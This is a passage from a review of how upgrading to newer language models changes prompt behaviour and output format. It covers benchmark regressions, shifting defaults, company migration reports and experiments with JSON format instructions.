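To check the whole procedure, they pooled the 100 results for each item, split them at random between two imaginary versions and repeated the analysis 1,000 times. In at least 95% of repetitions, no item counted as changed. The changes in the table are therefore very unlikely to be sampling noise.

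| Migration | Benchmark | Change in average (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
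| | Omni-MATH hard | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

Every row has both gains and losses. A developer who moved from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 because the IFBench average had risen would have had 25 out of 300 prompts fail much more often. Changing the 20-point minimum makes little difference. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, 14.0% of IFBench prompts got worse with a minimum of 10 points, and 12.7% with a minimum of 25.

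Xu and Wu also drew one of the 50 runs at random for each item and model, to see what a single test would have shown. Across the nine rows, 175 items appeared to go from right to wrong, but only 87 of these were reliable regressions. Of the 202 reliable regressions in the full data, 105 appeared unchanged in the single draw and 10 looked like improvements.

The IFBench results bear most directly on output format. Its official checker scores each reply both strictly and loosely.

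| Model | Pass strict scoring | Pass loose scoring only | Fail both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 62.8% | 6.3% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.6% | 5.1% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.7% | 9.0% | 30.2% |

From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points and the loose score by 0.04. Almost all of the strict decline came from replies that would have passed if not for a surface fault. This is good evidence that Sol matched the exact form less often, but no sign that it was worse at interpreting the prompts. After migrating to Sol, a program with a strict parser loses 3.9 points, while one that first removes these faults loses almost nothing. Both would pay for longer replies, because the average request on IFBench used 36% more tokens with Sol.

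However, IFBench checks only whether a reply obeys its constraints, so the loose score does not measure whether the content is accurate or the answer is good. Xu and Wu also report the loose score only as an average, and by their own argument a steady average may hide gains and losses on individual prompts.

The share of replies that passed only under loose scoring fell from 6.3% with GPT-5.4 to 5.1% with GPT-5.5, so compliance with the requested format did not get steadily worse. Format also did not cause Sol's decline in mathematics, where wrong answers rose from 2,326 to 2,555 out of 5,000 while format failures fell from 26 to none.

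### When the prompt leaves a requirement out

To study how defaults change between model versions, a researcher needs to know which requirements a prompt leaves out. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, collected 60 requirements that a developer might reasonably have for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Some came from published prompts, and a language model proposed others. They kept a requirement only if at least one of three people considered it important.

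Each task had 20 requirements, and each prompt stated 10 of them. The researchers rotated the selection so that every requirement appeared in the same number of prompts. This let them compare how often a model met a requirement when the prompt stated it and when it did not. Scripts or language models checked the replies, and the language-model checks agreed with people 95.6% of the time.

Models met a requirement 22.6 percentage points less often on average when the prompt left it out. Yet in 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. This happened in 70.7% of cases for format requirements, such as opening with a short summary, and in 22.9% for conditional requirements, such as warning about bad weather.

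Yang and colleagues then ran the same prompts on three dated versions of GPT-4o and on the 70-billion-parameter models of Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3. Most results stayed about the same or improved, while 22.9% got worse. After an update, compliance fell by more than 20 points for 5.9% of the requirements left out of the prompt, nearly twice the share for stated ones. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, replies became 48% less likely to be easy to skim and 14% less likely to mention customer support.

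These are changed defaults. Nobody had asked for skimmable text, so a model that stopped producing it was still following its instructions. A developer would probably not notice the change, because tests usually cover only what the prompt specifies.

Stating every requirement doesn't fully solve the problem, because performance in the same study fell by as much as 19% as the number of stated requirements grew. This fits Eliav's results with long lists of rules. Yang and colleagues therefore built a program that searches for the requirements worth stating and omits those the model already meets. It raised accuracy and made the prompts 43% shorter. But a prompt that relies on one version's defaults can fail when those defaults change, so a developer who uses this method should repeat the search for every new version and keep testing the requirements the prompt omits.

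The evidence from newer models is more limited. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting*, a post by a company that ranks models, describes 711 business workflows in which the model reads and changes records. Every GPT-5.6 configuration scored below the matching GPT-5.5 configuration. In two thirds of the failures on workflows that GPT-5.5 reliably passed and GPT-5.6 reliably failed, the model took an extra action, such as creating a duplicate record, or wrote a wrong value. The newer models almost never failed to find the information they needed.

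Extra actions seem to come from a change in the model's default about when to stop. In the help desk example, the model would open a second ticket for Dana's email because no instruction told it to open only one. If the model writes a wrong value, the error is harder to classify because any of the three failures could have caused it.

### One update with opposite effects under two prompts

The same model update can help one prompt and harm another for the same task. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) studied models that grade a passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3. People had already graded the passages, which came from two public collections dated 2019 and 2020. A model's grade counted as correct only if it matched the human grade exactly.

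One prompt, UMBRELA, describes the grades, takes the model through a few steps and asks for a grade. The other, EXAM, uses a rubric of model-written questions that a relevant passage should answer. The model under test rates from 0 to 5 how well the passage answers each question, and the ratings determine the grade. Yu and colleagues had the oldest model in each family write the questions and reused them for all later versions, so that only the grading could change.

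These are the results for the move from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini:

| Prompt | Exact matches, 2019 | Exact matches, 2020 | Right before, wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMBRELA | 55.8% to 35.6% | 60.3% to 38.7% | 28.0% |
| EXAM | 39.0% to 45.1% | 50.4% to 51.4% | 11.5% |

Yu and colleagues describe the 28.0% as a share of the older model's correct judgements, but this is inconsistent with their accuracy figures. GPT-4o mini graded about 58% of the passages correctly with UMBRELA, so losing 28% of those would lower accuracy by at most about 16 points. Accuracy actually fell by more than 20 points. The percentages must therefore be shares of all the passages. GPT-5 mini misgraded about 48% of the passages that GPT-4o mini had graded correctly with UMBRELA, and about 25% with EXAM, even though the average improved with EXAM.

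The fall under UMBRELA looks more like a change in the model's default grading than a misunderstanding of the prompt. Yu and colleagues also report the correlation between the model's grades and the human ones, which stays high if a model orders the passages well but grades them all too harshly or too generously. On the 2020 passages, the correlation barely changed, from 0.550 to 0.544, while exact matches fell by more than a third. On the 2019 passages, the correlation fell from 0.609 to 0.557. GPT-5 mini still ranked passages by relevance about as well as before, but it seems to have set the boundaries between grades differently, and the prompt's descriptions of those boundaries leave room for judgement. This is an inference from the two measures, as Yu and colleagues did not analyze the GPT models' errors.

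They analyzed errors for Gemini Flash, which they tested in versions 2.5 to 3.8. For each lost judgement, they gave Gemini 3.8 Flash the reasoning of an older and a newer version and asked it to identify the newer version's main mistake. With UMBRELA, the most common mistake was giving too much weight to one aspect of the passage (31.3%), followed by reading the criteria too strictly (13.9%). With EXAM, it was grading slightly relevant passages 0 (33.3%). Formatting errors accounted for 4.6% of the losses with UMBRELA and none with EXAM. Misunderstanding the basic meaning of the query or passage accounted for 0.6% with UMBRELA and 0.2% with EXAM.

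In another 18.3% of the EXAM losses, the model's reasoning was sound but its final grade contradicted its reasoning. None of the three kinds of misreading describes these cases well.

The accuracy of these labels depends on Gemini 3.8 Flash, which assigned them. It was also one of the versions under study, and it had the correct grade before it looked for a mistake. Yu and colleagues checked 50 of the nearly 12,000 labels by hand and agreed with them.

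Neither prompt was safer in general. Yu and colleagues suggest that the rubric made GPT-5 mini more stable by giving it explicit steps, but from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash the losses were larger with EXAM (11.5%) than with UMBRELA (4.8%). Some updates changed little. From Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, 2.3% of the passages went from right to wrong with UMBRELA. Exact matches with EXAM on the 2019 passages changed much more, falling from 47.9% for Qwen 2.5 7B to 15.2% for Qwen 3 8B, then rising to 56.4% for Qwen 3.5 9B. A developer who upgraded directly from Qwen 2.5 7B to Qwen 3.5 9B would have seen the improvement but not the drop in between.

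Each model graded each passage once. When Yu and colleagues repeated the 2019 test three times with Gemini Flash, overall accuracy hardly changed, but individual grades could still have varied between runs. Some of the smaller loss rates may therefore be partly noise, though the 20-point fall for GPT-5 mini is far too large to be explained that way.

### Evidence that newer models misunderstand the task

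The evidence for this failure is weaker than for the other two. In the most striking case, Simpson and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on legal classification. One task asked whether a contract clause restricts a party from suing or contesting the other's rights. The benchmark's standard prompt gives a few solved examples and then the clause. GPT-5.4 answered "yes" in 304 of 308 cases, although about half of the correct answers were "no".

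The researchers then removed the examples, leaving only the rule, the clause and an instruction to answer yes or no. On the 154 cases set aside for the final comparison, accuracy rose from 53.9% to 92.9%, and the share of "yes" answers fell from 98.7% to 45.5%. GPT-5.4 could do the task, so the prompt with examples must have triggered the bias. Every "yes" was in a valid format, so a parser would have accepted them all.

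Simpson and colleagues ran no earlier GPT model, so their result does not show that an update caused the problem. It does show that a prompt can work on one company's models and fail on another's, because the two Claude models they ran scored 96% and 97% with the same examples. GPT-5.4 had a similar bias on four other classification tasks, but the researchers tried the simpler prompt on only one of the five. They work for a company that makes a rule engine to compete with language models on such decisions, which gives them a reason to report poor results for GPT-5.4, though not to report the prompt that fixed them.

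In *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, Khan (2025) gave GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and GPT-5 school mathematics problems with three prompts: the bare problem, a request to think step by step, and a list of rules that told the model to use only the information given and no common sense. On a sample of 100 problems, GPT-4o did best with the rules, getting 97 correct against 93 with the step-by-step prompt. GPT-5 did better with the step-by-step prompt, scoring 96.4% over 1,317 problems against 94.0% with the rules.

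Khan attributes the reversal to GPT-5 reading too literally. One problem says that a phone is "two times older" than another, which in ordinary English means twice as old. With the rules, GPT-5 added twice the other phone's age to that age and got three times the age. In another case, it did not take "the same price" to mean the same price per cup. If Khan is right, rules that kept an older model from guessing caused a newer one to misunderstand plain language.

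There are several reasons to doubt Khan's results. He ran each model only once on each problem, and the advantage for GPT-4o amounts to four problems. In the sample he checked by hand, GPT-5 made only three errors with the rules. The rules also required a label before the final answer, and the scoring program looked for that label first, so replies to some prompts were easier to score than others. Khan's identifier for GPT-5 is dated October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released that model, so it is unclear which model he tested.

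### Cases where the newer model mattered more than the prompt

Other comparisons suggest that developers have less to worry about. In *GPT-5 Model Corrected GPT-4V's Chart Reading Errors, Not Prompting*, Yang and Chen (2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 on 107 questions about charts, five times each, with three prompts. One kept the original benchmark's general instructions, one contained only the question, and one replaced the instructions with GPT-5's description of the chart's appearance. GPT-5 scored roughly 20 to 40 points higher than GPT-4o, and the choice of prompt had no significant effect overall.

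The study's design favors that conclusion. Yang and Chen chose questions that GPT-4V, an earlier model, had always got wrong, so their test could not detect cases where later models fail on questions GPT-4V answered correctly. Their prompts also varied the background information more than the required answer format.

Questions with a numerical answer were an exception to their main result. For these, they measured error as the distance between the logarithms of the model's answer and the correct one. With the original instructions, GPT-5's error was 0.244 lower than GPT-4o's. In their statistical model, switching to the chart descriptions removed nearly all of this advantage, reducing it by 0.219 to 0.025.

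Two smaller pieces of evidence also favor newer models. *Beyond Poetry* (2026) tested models on writing classical Arabic rhymed prose. GPT-4o improved when the prompt included examples, while GPT-5.4 mini did about equally well with every prompt. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that prompts the search company Tursio had tuned for an old version of GPT-4 still passed 98% and 97.3% of its tests on two later models.

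Whether newer models depend less on the structure of the prompt seems to vary by family. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, had pairs of older and newer models write Python functions with five prompt structures, including a bare request, a request with two examples and a request to reason step by step. They ran each prompt three times. These are the average numbers of functions, out of 195, that passed their tests:

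| Model | Bare request | With two examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.7 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | 85.0 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 72.0 | 68.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.7 | 74.3 |

The examples helped the newer GPT model, GPT-4o, less than the older one. They lowered the older Qwen model's score and slightly raised the newer one's. These differences are small, between two and eight functions, and the models are old by 2026 standards. GPT-4o still responded to the structure of the prompt, and it clearly benefited from a longer one that showed both correct and incorrect reasoning, averaging 90.3 functions.

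The table also leaves out most format failures. Rudyk and colleagues dropped 23 of the original 218 tasks for every model because at least one reply to each contained no usable code, hit the length limit or repeated itself endlessly. This makes the comparison of working code cleaner, but a developer whose program has to extract the code would count such replies as failures.

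## Reports from deployed systems and advice from model makers

Some companies have published accounts of what broke when they moved a working product to a new model. These accounts involve real prompts and parsers, so they can reveal failures that benchmarks miss. They are harder to interpret than experiments, because a company under a deadline often changes several things at once and has little reason to write about a migration that went smoothly.

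### Tursio's move from GPT-4-32k

Tursio sells a search application that lets people query a company's databases in ordinary English. The model turns each question into pieces of SQL, the standard language for database queries, and the application runs them. According to *Prompt Migration*, one question triggers 33 model calls on average. One kind of call extracts filters, the conditions that decide which rows to include. For a question about males after 2009, the right output is:

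```
filters: [Gender='Male', Registration_Date>'2009']
```

Tursio built the application on GPT-4-32k in 2023 and moved to GPT-4.5-preview after OpenAI announced GPT-4-32k's retirement. OpenAI soon gave only three months' notice that it would shut down GPT-4.5-preview, and Tursio then moved to GPT-4.1.

In simplified form, the old filter prompt told the model to extract SQL filters, use underscores in column names and leave those names unquoted, and then gave a few examples. The instructions didn't describe the form of the whole reply or what to return when a question had no filters.

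These prompts passed every regression test on GPT-4-32k but only 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. Tursio's customers run thousands of queries a day, so if the tests resemble real questions, a 2% failure rate means dozens of bad searches daily.

The failures included all three kinds of misreading. Both newer models misread the column TIMES_LATE as a measure of time. Only GPT-4.5-preview broke the output format, sometimes by printing messages such as "could not find ..", which the program couldn't interpret. GPT-4.1 had different defaults. When a question asked about a trend "over time", it left out the instruction to sort the rows, which nobody had told it to include. *Prompt Migration* doesn't count the failures by type, so the share due to format is unknown.

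The new filter prompt specifies a list in square brackets, sets rules for commas and quotation marks, and requires an empty list when there are no filters. It also includes an instruction to infer columns that the question only implies. GPT-4.1 passed every test with the new prompts, which had grown from a few lines to a page.

Tursio's engineers concluded that GPT-4 worked best with flexible prompts and understood implicit meaning, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5-preview needed more explicit structure. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1* partly supports them on GPT-4.1, explaining that the model follows instructions more literally than its predecessors and infers unstated rules less readily, so prompts written for older models may need to be changed. But it also advises that one firm, clear sentence is almost always enough to correct unwanted behavior.

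Tursio's results don't show how much of that page was necessary. The rewrite changed the intent instructions and the output template together, so either could have restored the score. *Prompt Migration* also gives no results for the new prompts on the other two models. An explicit prompt might have worked on all three, in which case the old prompt was too vague and GPT-4-32k happened to return the intended output anyway.

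The 100% scores are also weaker evidence than they seem, because Tursio's engineers rewrite the prompts for failed tasks and rerun the tests until everything passes. Accuracy on questions they hadn't used while rewriting would be a better measure.

For later migrations, Tursio assembled 110 questions from production use. The easy ones state their operations explicitly, the moderate ones reword them, and the hard ones leave something implicit, as in a question about which employees had more than five tasks "over last two months". The first migration took a couple of months, and the engineers say the new procedure cuts this to a couple of weeks.

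### A migration in which the old prompt held up

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a model migration at Verint, which makes customer-service software. Verint's question-answering system handles 5.3 million chats a month. The model must answer from supplied documents and return XML, which marks each part of a text with named tags. Its output must include a flag for questions it can't answer. Claude 3 Haiku was near retirement, so Verint tested eleven possible replacements from several companies.

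Three of them had trouble with the XML. Verint dropped OpenAI's two gpt-oss models but fixed the third model, Qwen3-32B, by adding examples of correctly formatted output to the prompt. With that one addition, Qwen's accuracy was higher than Haiku's by an estimated 9.8 points on Verint's own questions and 6.4 points on HotpotQA, a public question set.

The team also tried five rewritten prompts, two written by hand and three produced with automatic tools, on another candidate, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. None was clearly better than the old prompt on both test sets. Two of the automatic prompts raised the score on Verint's questions by 7 to 8 points, but they made the model decline to answer more often and didn't improve its score on HotpotQA. The third lowered the HotpotQA score by 3.3 points.

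Casey and colleagues conclude that the old prompt carried over surprisingly well, even to other companies' models. This conflicts less directly with Tursio's experience than it may seem, because Verint compared only average correctness, which can hide losses on individual questions, while Tursio started from a perfect score and counted every failure.

### Advice to shorten prompts

OpenAI's recent guides give different advice for each model generation, and the default style they describe keeps changing. The table draws on OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, *Using GPT-5.5*, *Using GPT-5.6* and *Using GPT-6*, and on its GPT-6.2 guide.

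| Model | Advice about the prompt | Default style of reply |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Start with the smallest prompt that passes your tests | Structured, sometimes with too many bullet lists |
| GPT-5.5 | Start afresh; describe the result and leave out the steps | Concise and direct |
| GPT-5.6 | Remove repetition, one group of instructions at a time | More concise than GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Look for conflicting instructions | Detailed, with lists, tables and Markdown |
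| GPT-6.2 Astra | Reconsider requests such as "be concise" | Concise and direct |

A request for brevity that suited GPT-6 Astra may therefore be unnecessary with GPT-6.2 Astra, or make its replies too short. Leiter (2025), in *You should be rewriting your prompts*, drew on experience with the coding product v0 to make the general point a year earlier that developers write such instructions to counter a model's defaults, and that the defaults change. The GPT-6.2 guide still offers several long passages for developers to add if they see a particular problem, so it doesn't recommend short prompts in general.

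OpenAI's advice for GPT-5.5 matters most for programs that parse the reply. OpenAI recommends moving the schema from the prompt to Structured Outputs where possible, which shortens the prompt and has the provider enforce the format. It also recommends saving words like "always" and "never" for rules without exceptions, such as required output fields.

OpenAI's only figures for shorter prompts come from the GPT-5.6 guide. In a sample of internal tests on coding agents, shorter system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and reduced token use by 41–66%. OpenAI calls these figures directional and doesn't describe the tests. It also has an interest in presenting its new models as cheap and easy to adopt.

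Anthropic reports a similar result in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026). The company says it removed over 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, for Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. For example, it replaced strict limits on code comments with a request to match the surrounding code.

A finding of "no measurable loss" depends on which tests were run. In April 2026, Anthropic added a line to the same product's system prompt that limited final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that several weeks of testing had shown no harm. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one test, and Anthropic removed the line.

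Anthropic's cut inspired *Prompts are the new legacy code*, by the cloud-hosting company Upsun. Upsun removed about 80% of its code-review agent's system prompt, along with four sub-agents (separate model runs that each checked the code for a different kind of problem). Both versions ran on Claude Opus 5. Upsun found no change in quality, and reviews cost less than half as much and finished about 25% faster.

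Upsun removed the instructions and the sub-agents together, so its results don't show how much of the savings, if any, came from the shorter prompt. Removing the sub-agents probably accounts for much of the savings, because all four had read the same files.

The quality result rests on 25 handwritten cases. A prompt that fails 11% of the time would still pass 25 cases in a row about one time in twenty. At first the lean prompt failed cases that the old one had passed, and Upsun removed five of them from the set. Upsun argues that the old prompt had passed these only because one of its phrases happened to match them. That may well be true, since months of fixing failed tests one by one can fit a prompt to its tests. But removing cases after seeing the results also favors the new prompt, and fresh cases would have been a fairer check.

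### Whether the two kinds of advice conflict

Tursio started with a prompt of a few lines that left much unsaid, while Upsun started with one that had accumulated rules over months. Much of what Tursio added was information about its own parser and database that no model could infer, such as how to write a column name. Upsun removed instructions on how to review code, which a strong model can do without them.

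Much of what Tursio added is consistent with OpenAI's newer guides. For SQL and JSON, the GPT-5.4 guide recommends telling the model to output only the requested format, without code fences, and not to invent tables or fields. The rule about same-day deadlines has to stay in the help-desk prompt because it is the company's own policy. If the prompt also told the model to read each email twice and list the facts before deciding, those steps could probably be removed.

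The models also differ in whether they can reason before they answer. GPT-4.1 doesn't, but the newer models in these reports can, and OpenAI's general prompting guide says the two types may need different prompts. The GPT-5.4 guide says that prompts for the smaller mini and nano versions often have to be longer and more explicit, because those models are less likely to fill in missing steps.

The evidence on examples is mixed. They fixed Qwen's XML at Verint and were part of Tursio's new prompts, but Anthropic found that examples of tool use narrowed what its newest models would try. That may be a good reason to omit examples when the model has to choose an approach, but not when a parser accepts only one form. None of these companies reports running short and long versions of the same prompt on both an older and a newer model, which would test the idea directly.

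### Formatting rules in Claude's system prompts

Model makers also rewrite their own format instructions. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Breunig (2026) compared the system prompts for Claude Fable 5.0 and 5.1, using a public collection of leaked prompts.

The 5.0 prompt told the model to write reports and explanations in prose, without bullet points, unless the user asked for a list. The 5.1 prompt permits lists whenever the content has enough parts for them to help. It rules out formatting in personal or emotional conversations, with the stated reason that formatting makes them feel formal. Breunig partly blames the 5.0 rule for Fable 5's habit of packing short, list-like points into dense paragraphs.

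In another line, Anthropic tells the model to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Breunig thinks this is a quick fix for a habit that training hadn't removed. Anthropic added and removed similar instructions in the prompts from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5. Breunig thinks this happened because Anthropic trains many instructions into the next model, which makes them unnecessary in the prompt, but some of the old habits later return.

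The revision shortened some rules, such as the detailed guidance on how many searches to run, which became a single sentence. It lengthened others, such as the definition of sensitive financial information. Breunig compared only the prompts and did not test any replies, so the reasons for the changes are guesses. Anthropic may have changed the rule on lists because Fable 5.1 had different defaults, or because the rule was also a bad one for Fable 5.0.

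### Complaints about GPT-5 and faults outside the model

Posts on OpenAI's developer forum describe format failures with GPT-5 models. These posts can't show how common the failures are, because developers whose prompts kept working have no reason to post. It is also often unclear whether the model or the software around it caused the failure.

Rinat reported in *Harmony-based GPT-5 models return malformed structured outputs (SDK ≥ 1.100.2)* that GPT-5 models sometimes returned several JSON objects on separate lines, even when the request included a schema. The parser accepted the first object and failed on the second. Another developer got the same object twice through Microsoft's Azure service. Switching to GPT-4o solved the problem for Rinat, which suggests a regression in the model.

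Rinat suspected the software instead. GPT-5 models use a new response format called Harmony, and if the service joins several messages into one text, the combined text can be invalid even when each object in it is valid. Switching to GPT-4o changes both the model and the response format, so that test doesn't show which explanation is right, and the thread doesn't establish the cause.

In *GPT-5 models not following system prompts*, a developer described a website generator whose prompt asks for dashed marker lines around each file. The developer complained that GPT-4 models included the markers but GPT-5 models left markers out, spoiling 4 of 12 runs. The named models were all mini or nano versions. One reply blamed the prompt, which splits its format instructions between two sections with a list of other rules in between.

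The code in the post suggests another possible cause. The parser skips the dashed lines, so a missing marker alone shouldn't break it. But it saves only text inside code fences, and the prompt forbids Markdown. If the posted code is what the tool runs, a reply that followed the prompt exactly would produce no files. The older models may have kept the tool working by adding fences despite the prompt.

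Users of Claude Code also complained in early 2026 that the model had become worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in its products, one of which was the 100-word limit. The second lowered the default reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers. The third was a bug that, once a session had been idle for over an hour, deleted the model's earlier reasoning after every turn. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic says the changes didn't affect its API, which developers use to call the models directly. This account suits Anthropic because it clears the model of blame, and outsiders can't inspect the internal records behind it. But the company did admit to three mistakes and reversed or fixed all of them.

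## Experiments that tighten written format instructions

A developer who gets replies in the wrong format usually tries firmer wording first, perhaps by naming the fields, forbidding extra text or showing an example. Companies that report on such changes tend to make several at once, so it is rarely clear which words helped. Researchers can keep the model and the task fixed and change only the instructions, or let a program search for better prompts and then look at what it changed. None of the results below used provider-enforced schemas.

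### Naming and describing the fields

In *From Prompts to Templates*, Mao, He and Chen (2025) collected 2,163 prompt templates from open-source programs, including some from Uber and Microsoft. A prompt template is a prompt with blanks that the program fills in for each request. Apart from ordinary text, developers requested JSON output most often. Of the templates for JSON output, 36% specified only the format, 20% also named the fields, and 44% named and described them.

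If the help-desk company asked only for JSON, the model might name the same field "sender" for one email and "requester" for the next. Both replies would parse, but a program that looks for "requester" would not find it in the first.

Mao and colleagues compared the three kinds of request by taking templates from real programs, filling them with sample data and rewriting each one all three ways. Two people rated the replies from 1 to 5.

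| Request | Format, Llama 3 70B | Format, GPT-4o | Content, Llama 3 70B | Content, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON only | 3.09 | 3.21 | 3.70 | 3.50 |
| JSON with field names | 4.66 | 4.86 | 4.02 | 4.30 |
| JSON with names and descriptions | 4.90 | 4.96 | 4.47 | 4.53 |

Naming the fields accounted for most of the improvement in format. Part of that improvement comes from the scoring, because the raters looked for consistent field names, which the JSON-only prompts didn't supply. Descriptions added little to the format score but raised the content score by 0.45 points for Llama and 0.23 for GPT-4o. This makes sense, because a description such as "how urgent the problem is, not how upset the sender sounds" is an intent instruction inside the output template.

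The models still sometimes wrote explanations around the JSON, so Mao and colleagues added one sentence to the 15 most detailed prompts: "Do not provide any other output text beyond the JSON string". The share of replies without explanations rose from 40% to 100% for Llama and from 87% to 100% for GPT-4o. But they did not count code fences as extra text, and about one reply in six had one, which a strict parser would have rejected.

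When the prompt contained a long document, moving the instructions from before the document to after it also raised the instruction-following score, from 3.72 to 4.63 for Llama and from 4.26 to 4.60 for GPT-4o. The difference was larger with longer documents.

### The same additions in different tasks

Firmer instructions can help one task and harm another, as Commey (2026), in *When "Better" Prompts Hurt*, found with two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on a desktop computer. There were three tasks with 30 cases each:

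- In extraction, the model turned texts such as invoices and support tickets into JSON. The whole reply had to parse.
- In cited answers, it answered questions from a supplied text and had to include citation markers and certain expected words.
- In instruction following, it had to meet requirements such as a set number of sentences, or refuse a request.

Each case ran once with each of five prompts. The baseline combined a prompt written for the task with a minimal system prompt. The other four kept this prompt and made one addition each:

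- a short wrapper about following instructions;
- generic rules at the end of the user message;
- a full system prompt with stronger instructions about the output;
- general guidance that explicitly preserved the task's own requirements, such as JSON only or answers only from the source.

These are the numbers of cases, out of 30, that passed every check:

| Task and model | Baseline | Wrapper | Generic rules | Full system prompt | Preserving guidance |
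|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction, Llama | 0 | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Extraction, Qwen | 4 | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Cited answers, Llama | 19 | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Cited answers, Qwen | 26 | 24 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Instruction following, Llama | 20 | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Instruction following, Qwen | 20 | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |

The full system prompt eliminated nearly all extraction failures for both models. With the baseline, most failures were code fences, explanations or malformed JSON, so the prompt needed more detail about the output.

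The generic rules raised Qwen's extraction score from 4 to 22 but cut its score for cited answers from 26 to 9. That drop is too large to be chance, because the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap (70–95% for the baseline and 17–48% with the rules). The 21 answers that failed weren't necessarily false, since the checks looked only for citation markers and expected words. The added rules may have interfered with the citation requirement, much as Eliav's models followed each rule less reliably when given more rules.

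Commey included the preserving guidance to test whether an addition does harm only when it conflicts with the task. Both models did worse on cited answers with this guidance, but one by only three cases and the other by five, which could easily be chance.

An earlier test in Commey's appendix had the opposite result for extraction. On 20 handwritten cases, all of which are also in the larger set, Llama passed all 20 with its baseline prompt and 18 with the "improved" one. In the later test it passed none with the baseline. The most likely reason is a change in scoring, since the later test rejects JSON with other text around it. If so, the full system prompt's rise from 0 to 28 is an improvement in strict validity, and a program that removes fences and explanations would have gained much less from that prompt.

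Commey wrote the prompts, cases and checks, and generated the extra cases from templates, so the 30 cases in each task are less varied than 30 separately written cases would be. Commey also ran compressed versions of models from 2024, and current hosted models may need less help with JSON. The help-desk company would still have to test a new rule on each of its calls, because a rule that fixes the ticket record could make the drafted answer worse.

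### Banning the code fence

One short instruction can determine whether a program can use any of a model's replies. In *When Correct Isn't Usable*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) tested AloLab, a program that automatically rewrites system prompts. They work for Alomana, which developed AloLab.

AloLab starts from a handwritten prompt and revises it three times. In each round, the target model answers a set of sample problems, and code checks whether each reply is valid JSON and whether the answer is right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then looks for patterns in the failures and rewrites the prompt. AloLab keeps the prompt that does best on a separate set of problems. The main measure was the share of replies that were both valid and correct.

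For school mathematics problems, the handwritten prompt asked for a JSON object with fields for the reasoning and the answer but didn't mention code fences. Gemma 2 9B put every reply in a fence, so it scored 0%, although 88.4% of its answers were correct. The first rewrite told the model to output only a raw JSON object and not to wrap it in a fence, and Gemma's score rose to about 80% on the problems AloLab used to choose between prompts. Across five runs of AloLab, the final prompts averaged 87.4% on 1,319 new problems.

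GPT-4o had the same problem, and the same fix took it from 0% to 95.2%. A small model's limitations therefore can't fully explain the fences.

Galeone and colleagues argue that nobody could have written the ban on fences without first seeing how Gemma behaved. But OpenAI's GPT-5.4 guide already recommends such a line, and the developer would have seen the fences in the first few replies. A few lines of code that remove fences might have worked just as well. With the original prompt, a lenient parser found correct answers in 88.4% of Gemma's replies and 95.7% of GPT-4o's, slightly more than the rewritten prompts achieved.

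AloLab made a more original fix to the prompt for a harder set of mathematics problems. The handwritten prompt had suggested LaTeX, which writes a square root as `\sqrt`. In JSON, a backslash starts a special code, so an unescaped `\sqrt` makes the whole object invalid. AloLab changed the notation so that Llama 3.1 8B wrote "sqrt(5)" and "3/4", rather than telling it to escape its backslashes. The valid-output rate rose from 47.4% to 77.9%, and the share of replies that were both valid and correct rose from 8.5% to 39.0%. Firmer wording of the same request would probably have helped less, because the original output template suggested a notation that breaks JSON.

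Automatic rewriting didn't always work. In one of five runs with Qwen 2.5 7B on the school problems, a rewrite made nearly all of the model's JSON invalid, and AloLab never found a better prompt than the original. On the harder problems, two of Qwen's five runs ended with doubled backslashes that the scoring program couldn't read. When Claude 3 Haiku replaced Sonnet 4.5 as the rewriter for Llama 3.1 8B, the average score on the school problems fell from 84% to 61%, and three of five runs stayed below 50%.

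A ban on code fences doesn't work on every model either. Under Verma's standard prompt, which forbids them, GPT-4o never used one, but Claude Haiku 4.5 used one in every first attempt.

### Prompts that raise the score and delay the JSON

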